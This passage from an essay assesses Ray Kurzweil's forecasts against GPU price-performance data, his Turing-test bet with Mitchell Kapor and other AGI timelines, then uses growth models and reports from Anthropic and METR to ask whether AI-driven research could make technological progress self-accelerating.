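The prediction closest to Kurzweil's theory was about hardware. In his 1999 book's timeline, he predicted that the computing capacity of a human brain, which he then put at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second (cps), would cost $1,000 by 2019. Elsewhere the book gave a price of $4,000 for the same year. By 2005 he was more cautious. His later formula gives 5.5 × 10¹⁴ cps for 2019, about a thirty-sixth of the earlier figure, and 1.1 × 10¹⁷ cps for 2026.

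To compare these figures with real prices, we have to decide what counts as a calculation. Graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, work faster when they use less precise numbers. Scientific programs commonly use at least 32 binary digits (bits) per number, while neural networks can often work with 16 and sometimes with 4. Kurzweil's figures from 2000 onwards are for the simple operations of neural networks, so 16-bit speeds are probably the fairest comparison.

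The table uses Nvidia's published peak speeds for two graphics cards with a list price of $999. The RTX 2080 Ti was Nvidia's best consumer card at that price in 2019, and the RTX 5080 came out in January 2025.

| | RTX 2080 Ti | RTX 5080 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit calculations per second | 1.3 × 10¹³ | 5.6 × 10¹³ |
| 16-bit | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 4-bit | 4.3 × 10¹⁴ | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| Kurzweil's formula | 5.5 × 10¹⁴ (2019) | 5.0 × 10¹⁶ (2025) |

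In 2019 the 16-bit figure was about a fifth of what the formula gives, which is respectable for a curve that Kurzweil fitted to data from before 2005, but less than a hundredth of what he had predicted in 1999. The gap between the formula and actual cards has widened greatly since 2019, because the newer card is only twice as fast at 16 bits, while the formula rises about 90-fold between 2019 and 2025. The formula's figure for 2026 is almost 500 times the newer card's 16-bit speed and about 2,000 times its 32-bit speed. A 2026 card that gave twice the newer card's 16-bit speed for the same money would still fall short by a factor of nearly 250.

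The comparison favors Kurzweil in some ways, because it leaves out the rest of the computer and uses peak speeds that real programs seldom reach. Adjusting for inflation since 1999 would help him, but it would not quite double the figures for the newer card, which is far too little to close the gap.

Two cards cannot establish a trend, but a larger study found a similar slowdown. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. The 32-bit speed a dollar would buy doubled about every two and a half years, whereas Kurzweil's formula has it doubling every 11 to 14 months over that period. His own later figures also show a slowdown. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, he wrote that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, whereas his formula gives a rise of more than 200,000-fold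 between 2005 and 2023.

This failure matters more than the missing headsets because the shortfall is growing. Kurzweil therefore cannot say that his date was only a few years off, as he could when supercomputers fell short in 2009. If 16-bit speed per dollar doubles every two and a half years from its 2025 level, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ cps, his 2005 figure for one brain, in about 2039 instead of 2023.

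Luu argues that Kurzweil could have predicted this. Around 2000, even undergraduate courses taught that smaller transistors would soon stop delivering the usual gains in speed, but Kurzweil looked at the shape of the curve, not the engineering behind it. In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his record supported his model of continuing exponential trends and cast doubt mainly on his judgement of his own success. The model has since been wrong about price-performance.

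### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

Kurzweil's most important dated prediction is still unresolved. In 2002 he bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Their combined stake of $20,000 will go to a charity of the winner's choice. Kapor argued that human intelligence depends on having a body, emotions and a lifetime of experience, and that a machine could not pick these up from text well enough to survive close questioning.

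They negotiated much stricter rules than most published experiments use. Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, for two hours apiece. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as those of two of the three people.

Computers have already passed easier versions of the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025), each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knew internet culture, judges picked it over the real person 73 percent of the time. Without that role, they picked it 36 percent of the time. They picked ELIZA,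 a 1960s chatbot that mostly turns users' statements back into questions, 23 percent of the time.

It is harder for a machine to pass as human in a longer conversation. *The Imitation Game According to Turing* (Temtsin et al., 2025) set no time limit, and all but one of the participants identified the machine. The study used GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, so it doesn't show how the best systems of 2026 would do. But it is a reason not to treat success in a five-minute test as settling a bet about two-hour interviews.

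Kurzweil could also lose for reasons that have little to do with machine intelligence. Companies train their chatbots to say they are machines, and a system that knows far more than any person is easy to identify unless it hides its knowledge. Someone would have to prepare a computer specially for the deception and organise the contest before the deadline. A machine could also win by imitating conversation well while remaining worse than people at much of their work. In 1999 the Turing test seemed a reasonable stand-in for human-level AI, but language models have since made conversation one of the easier parts of it.

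Kurzweil has already considered losing the bet narrowly. In a film he made about the singularity, an AI character called Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. Kurzweil wrote that Kapor would then have won the money, but that his own vision of the future would have been "essentially correct". This is persuasive, because a forecast made in 1999 that came true after 34 years instead of 30 would be remarkably good, provided that the machine of 2033 did what he had said it would do.

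He has not moved the date since. In a June 2024 interview with the *Observer*, he still predicted 2029 for both human-level AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that can do everything any person can do, but better. He said AI might need a few more years to match the best people at some skills, such as writing an Oscar-winning screenplay. That qualification lets him claim success in 2029 even if AI still has obvious weaknesses.

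His date for life extension, by contrast, has moved repeatedly. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. Luu found that by 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029. By 2025 he had moved it to 2032. He had started from the claim that life expectancy was already rising by almost half a year annually, when the American figure was about 0.2 years.

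### What other forecasters expect

Other forecasters disagree about when AGI will arrive, partly because they define it differently. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, the dates listed in July 2026 were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reported a median date of 2050 from the institute's panel of experts and 2047 from people with outstanding forecasting records.

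| Forecast | What the AI must do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Pass a text-only Turing test, do well at language puzzles and school mathematics, and learn a difficult video game | 2028 |
| Kurzweil | Do everything that any person can do, but better | 2029 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | Pass a two-hour Turing test with pictures and sound, answer expert questions, write programs and assemble a model car | 2032 |
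| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |

Kurzweil's definition in the interview is the most demanding of the four, yet his date is almost the earliest. The Metaculus forecast closest to his date is for something much easier to achieve.

The institute's dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the typical expert thought 80 percent likely. Combining the two answers gives only about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050. But the institute has warned that recent benchmark results suggest its typical expert is substantially underestimating progress. Metaculus's dates may instead be too early, because its forecasters choose which questions to answer, and people who expect AGI soon may be more interested in the subject.

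Researchers' estimates have been moving towards Kurzweil's. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50 percent chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. Such a large change in one year suggests the researchers had no firm basis for either date, but it also makes Kurzweil's date of 2029 look much less eccentric than it did in 1999.

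### Why 2029 outlived the list for 2019

Most of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 failed, but the misses were mainly in certain areas. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* observed in 2020 that he had overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but had done better on software. Speech recognition and translation apps good enough for ordinary conversation had arrived only in the previous few years, and the methods of 1999 gave little reason to expect them by then. Human-level AI is also largely a matter of software, so his 2029 date for it may still be worth taking seriously.

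Some readers of the 2020 results suggested that Kurzweil might be right about what would happen but wrong about how long it would take. If everything arrives ten years late, the AI he expected in 2029 will come in 2039. If everything takes twice as long as he thought, it will come in 2059. But no single correction for optimism fits his whole record. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, a year before his deadline, while computing per dollar has fallen further behind his forecast every year.

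AI also advanced by a different route than he described. He expected cheap hardware to put a brain's worth of computing on every desk, and brain scans to supply the software. Instead, companies spent heavily on very large computers and trained neural networks on text people had written. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-4. If the training took 100 days, the machines averaged more than 2 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second, the capacity of over 200 human brains by Kurzweil's 2005 figure. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the training cost more than $100 million. Higher spending made up for hardware that was much more expensive than Kurzweil's curve predicted.

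If human-level AI arrives around 2029, Kurzweil will deserve credit for a date he has defended since 1999, when few experts agreed with him. It was always his central forecast, so it would be unfair to call it a lucky pick from a long list. But the credit would be for his judgement of how soon people would solve the problem, since neither the price curve nor the brain scans turned out as his derivation required.

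His date for the singularity has no such second route. He based 2045 on $1,000 buying 10²⁶ cps, and if 16-bit computing per dollar keeps doubling every two and a half years, that will not happen until about 2120.

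## Whether AI that does research would make technology self-driving

Kurzweil left people out of his equations. This was a mistake for the period his data cover, because scientists and engineers did the research, but it may not be a mistake for later periods. He assumes that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, which would be roughly true if computers did the research themselves. His extrapolation could therefore be roughly right about the 2030s despite misdescribing the 1970s.

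### Machines as researchers

In Jones's equation for ideas, dA/dt = θL^λA^φ, the L researchers need not be people. The number of human researchers depends on births, schools and careers. The number of machine researchers depends on how many computers a society can build and how efficiently the software runs on them, and both improve with technology, A. The simplest assumption is that research effort grows in proportion to A. Replacing L with A gives

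dA/dt = constant × A^(λ + φ)

Nothing on the right-hand side depends on people, so in this model technology drives itself, but whether it accelerates depends on the sum λ + φ. Growth slows if the sum is below 1, is exponential if it is exactly 1, and is hyperbolic if it is above 1. The hyperbolic case is one way to express Good's intelligence explosion as an equation.

The table shows the stock of knowledge when growth starts at 10 percent a year.

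| Year | λ + φ = 0.8 | λ + φ = 1 | λ + φ = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 21 |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | about 2,200 |
| 50 | 32 | 148 | – |
| 100 | 243 | about 22,000 | – |

If the sum is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15 percent longer than the last, and growth falls to 3.3 percent a year by year 100. If the sum is 1.3, each doubling takes about 19 percent less time than the last, and knowledge becomes infinite after 33 years. So replacing every researcher with a machine is not enough to cause an explosion.

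When computers do the research, Kurzweil's simplest model is the case where λ is 1 and φ is 0. Twice as many computers produce twice as many ideas, and past discoveries make new ones neither easier nor harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, he needs the much stronger assumption that φ is 1.

It is still more than Jones's estimate for the American economy allows. With λ at 1 and φ at −2, the sum is −1, so knowledge would grow only with the square root of time. For chips, where φ is about 0.8, the sum is about 1.8. If chip density started out growing 35 percent a year, it would become infinite in less than four years, a result that mainly shows how much the model leaves out.

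Research effort might also grow faster than A. A society that can manufacture researchers can keep spending its output on making more, so their number could grow by perhaps 30 percent a year, which no human population could do. Jones's formula for steady growth, λn/(1 − φ), then gives 10 percent a year even with φ at −2. Knowledge would double every seven years, compared with every 210 years if the number of researchers grew by 1 percent a year. Automated research could therefore make technology advance much faster without causing an explosion.

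### Tasks that only people can do

These calculations assume that machines do the whole job. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out what happens when machines do only part of it. Matt Clancy, in *What if we could automate invention?*, explains their result with a simplified example.

In his example, technology advances in steps, and each step takes twice as many years of inventors' work as the one before. If people do the inventing and their number doubles every century, society advances one step per century. If robots do all the inventing and each step lets society build ten times as many robots, each step takes a fifth as long as the last. After a step that took a century, the next three take 20 years, four years and less than one year. But if each step let society build less than twice as many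 robots, progress would slow down.

Now suppose that every step requires a very large number of tasks, none of which can be skipped. Each year machines take over 2.3 percent of the tasks that people still do, so after a century people do only a tenth of them. Inventors whose tasks have been automated move to the remaining ones. The labour available for each remaining task therefore grows by 2.3 percent a year, plus 0.7 percent from population growth. At 3 percent a year it doubles every 23 years, so society climbs one step every 23 years. This is more than four times as fast as before, but the pace never increases. It is the same whether machines do 1 percent of the tasks or 99 percent, because a step isn't finished until people have done their part.

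The example fits the history of research software quite well. Word processors, statistical packages and search engines took over one task after another, while economic growth stayed steady or slowed. Even with excellent software, chip designers needed 18 times the research effort.

The result depends on the human tasks being essential. Suppose machines can analyse data but only people can run experiments. If a laboratory can make as many discoveries with fewer experiments and much more analysis, the shortage of people matters little and growth can accelerate. Clancy thinks true bottlenecks are probably common in innovation, but this is a judgement that cannot be checked mathematically.

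The speed of automation matters too. If machines took over half of the remaining tasks every year, the labour available for each task people still did would roughly double annually, and society would advance about one step a year for as long as this continued. This progress would look much like a singularity to the people living through it, even if the growth rate never rose again.

### Experiments, chips and factories

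In AI research, computing power may be a tighter constraint than people, because researchers test ideas by training models with them. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to the final training of its models, and most of the rest went to experiments. A million machine researchers would have to share the same chips, so each could run fewer experiments, and it is unclear whether they could make up for this by thinking harder about each one.

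In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other. They looked at how leading AI companies changed their mix of the two as relative prices changed. A firm that can easily replace one with the other will buy much more of whichever becomes cheaper. Computing power and researchers were good substitutes under one set of assumptions but not under another, in which experiments have to grow along with the largest models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls these findings inconclusive.

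Better algorithms may also need bigger computers to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that advances in algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models, but by only 1.5 for small ones. If companies stopped building larger computers, new algorithms might help much less than they have so far. However, researchers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected larger computers. In that case, machine researchers with a fixed supply of chips might find different methods.

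Software cannot speed up construction in the same way. A chip factory takes years to build, and data centres need land, electricity and permits. At least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. This constraint matters for Kurzweil because he arrived at 2045 by counting calculations per second. Better algorithms would not help computers reach that number of calculations any sooner, but they could make it irrelevant if computers came to need far fewer calculations to do the same work.

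### How much of the research AI already does

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26 percent of this work as of August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means that AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90 percent of the work, AI at least collaborates, which means it does large parts of a task under close direction. It does not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

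To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated it was, so Anthropic was using its own product to rate that product.

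A more basic limitation is that the index counts tasks, and 26 percent of tasks need not produce 26 percent of the progress. If Aghion and his co-authors are right about essential tasks, the tasks that AI does not lead determine how fast research progresses.

Other figures show how fast the machines' share of the labour can grow. Anthropic said in documents for its stock-market listing that its internal use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Since April, the monthly value has exceeded the company's spending on staff, excluding pay in shares. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late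 August.

No population of human researchers could grow 250-fold in eight months. The first part of the critics' argument against Kurzweil, that births and schooling limit the supply of researchers, clearly does not apply to this kind of labour. It is less clear whether this labour can substitute for human researchers. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code that Anthropic added in September. The company was adding over 45 times as much code per engineer as in 2024, but nobody claims that its models improved 45 times as fast.

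### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI is already speeding up its own improvement enough to keep the process going. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps getting faster even when the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stay constant. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of AI into one number, and they follow the feedback through three links:

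1. Each 1 percent increase in research effort eventually improves the efficiency of algorithms by about 1 percent. They infer this from estimates that both roughly tripled each year.
2. Tripling the efficiency of algorithms raises a model's score by about 7 points.
3. A higher score makes the model more useful in research, which increases research effort.

For the feedback to sustain itself, those 7 points must in turn triple research effort, which is about 15 percent per point. Two successive Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, differed by one point.

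The third link is the hardest to measure. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released the older model in February 2025, studies had not yet clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, well short of 15 percent. On these figures, the feedback is about 0.6 times as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself.

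Even 9 percent is probably too high, because people tend to overrate how much AI helps them, and their labour is only one of the inputs to research. But the figure is an average over a period in which AI kept getting more useful, so the latest models may well add more per point than earlier ones did. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a METR note (2026) on the paper, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calculation "very loose".

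Feedback that cannot sustain itself can still have a large effect. Suppose that human researchers and computing power keep growing at their usual rate, and that AI adds to research effort with 0.6 times the strength the feedback needs to sustain itself. Each 1 percent of growth from these outside inputs produces another 0.6 percent through the feedback, then 0.36 percent, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 percent. Progress would eventually be two and a half times as fast as without AI, but it would settle at that rate, and it would slow down if people stopped adding researchers and chips. So if AI doubled the pace of research, that would not show that technology had begun to drive itself.

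### Twice the pace at Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems and also employs Cunningham and Whitfill. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing employees. METR concludes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

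The estimate rests on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR included models that Anthropic had not released. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4.

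METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. Anthropic's estimates were similar or slightly lower. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave a speed-up of 1.7. In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR calculated that one indicator in the private version of the August report implied a speed-up of 1.97.

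Faster hiring is an unlikely explanation. Anthropic's headcount grew more than fivefold in the 21 months to September 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues report that staff numbers at leading AI companies already grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Those figures cover all employees, so the share of staff doing research could have risen.

A new research method is a more plausible rival explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Such discoveries can speed up progress for a while, whether people or AI make them. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

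Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. METR also warns that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved. It seems fairly secure that Anthropic's models have been improving faster, but the estimate of how much of that acceleration AI caused is a judgement by people who saw the withheld data.

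### Removing the human limit or moving it

One reading of these figures is that machines are removing the limit that human researchers place on progress. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation from METR's report puts AI that fully builds its own successors less than a year away. METR found no convincing evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power within the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

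The other reading is that the limit has moved to the steps that people still do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic, now that Claude writes code faster than people can check it. The company compared this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design about how much a faster part can speed up the whole. If writing code takes half the time on a project, even instant coding can only double the pace.

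Amdahl's law could also reconcile two of METR's figures. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. If AI made 55 percent of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the overall pace would double. Large gains for individuals are therefore compatible with much smaller ones for the company. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, so the 55 percent is only illustrative.

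So far the second reading fits better. Anthropic has kept hiring, people supervise all the work that Claude leads, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some participants in a 2025 workshop saw AI as an ordinary extension of existing research software. Chip-design software is a good precedent for that view because it did not remove the need for more designers.

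But chip-design software never began to take over designers' judgement about what to try next. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which one of its models made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. Researchers at Anthropic also told METR of "signs of life" in fully autonomous work. As tasks are automated, the remaining human tasks can limit progress only while there are some left, and choosing what to investigate had seemed one of the least likely to be automated.

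If those tasks run out, they will probably run out first in AI software, where a computer can test an idea within hours. Cunningham and colleagues say the acceleration could stay narrow, with rapid progress in programming and mathematics but much less in fields where results are harder to check. Kurzweil's predictions also cover medicine, energy and manufacturing. A clinical trial takes years even if a machine designed the drug, so technology could become self-driving in AI research long before it does in the fields that he expects will transform human life.
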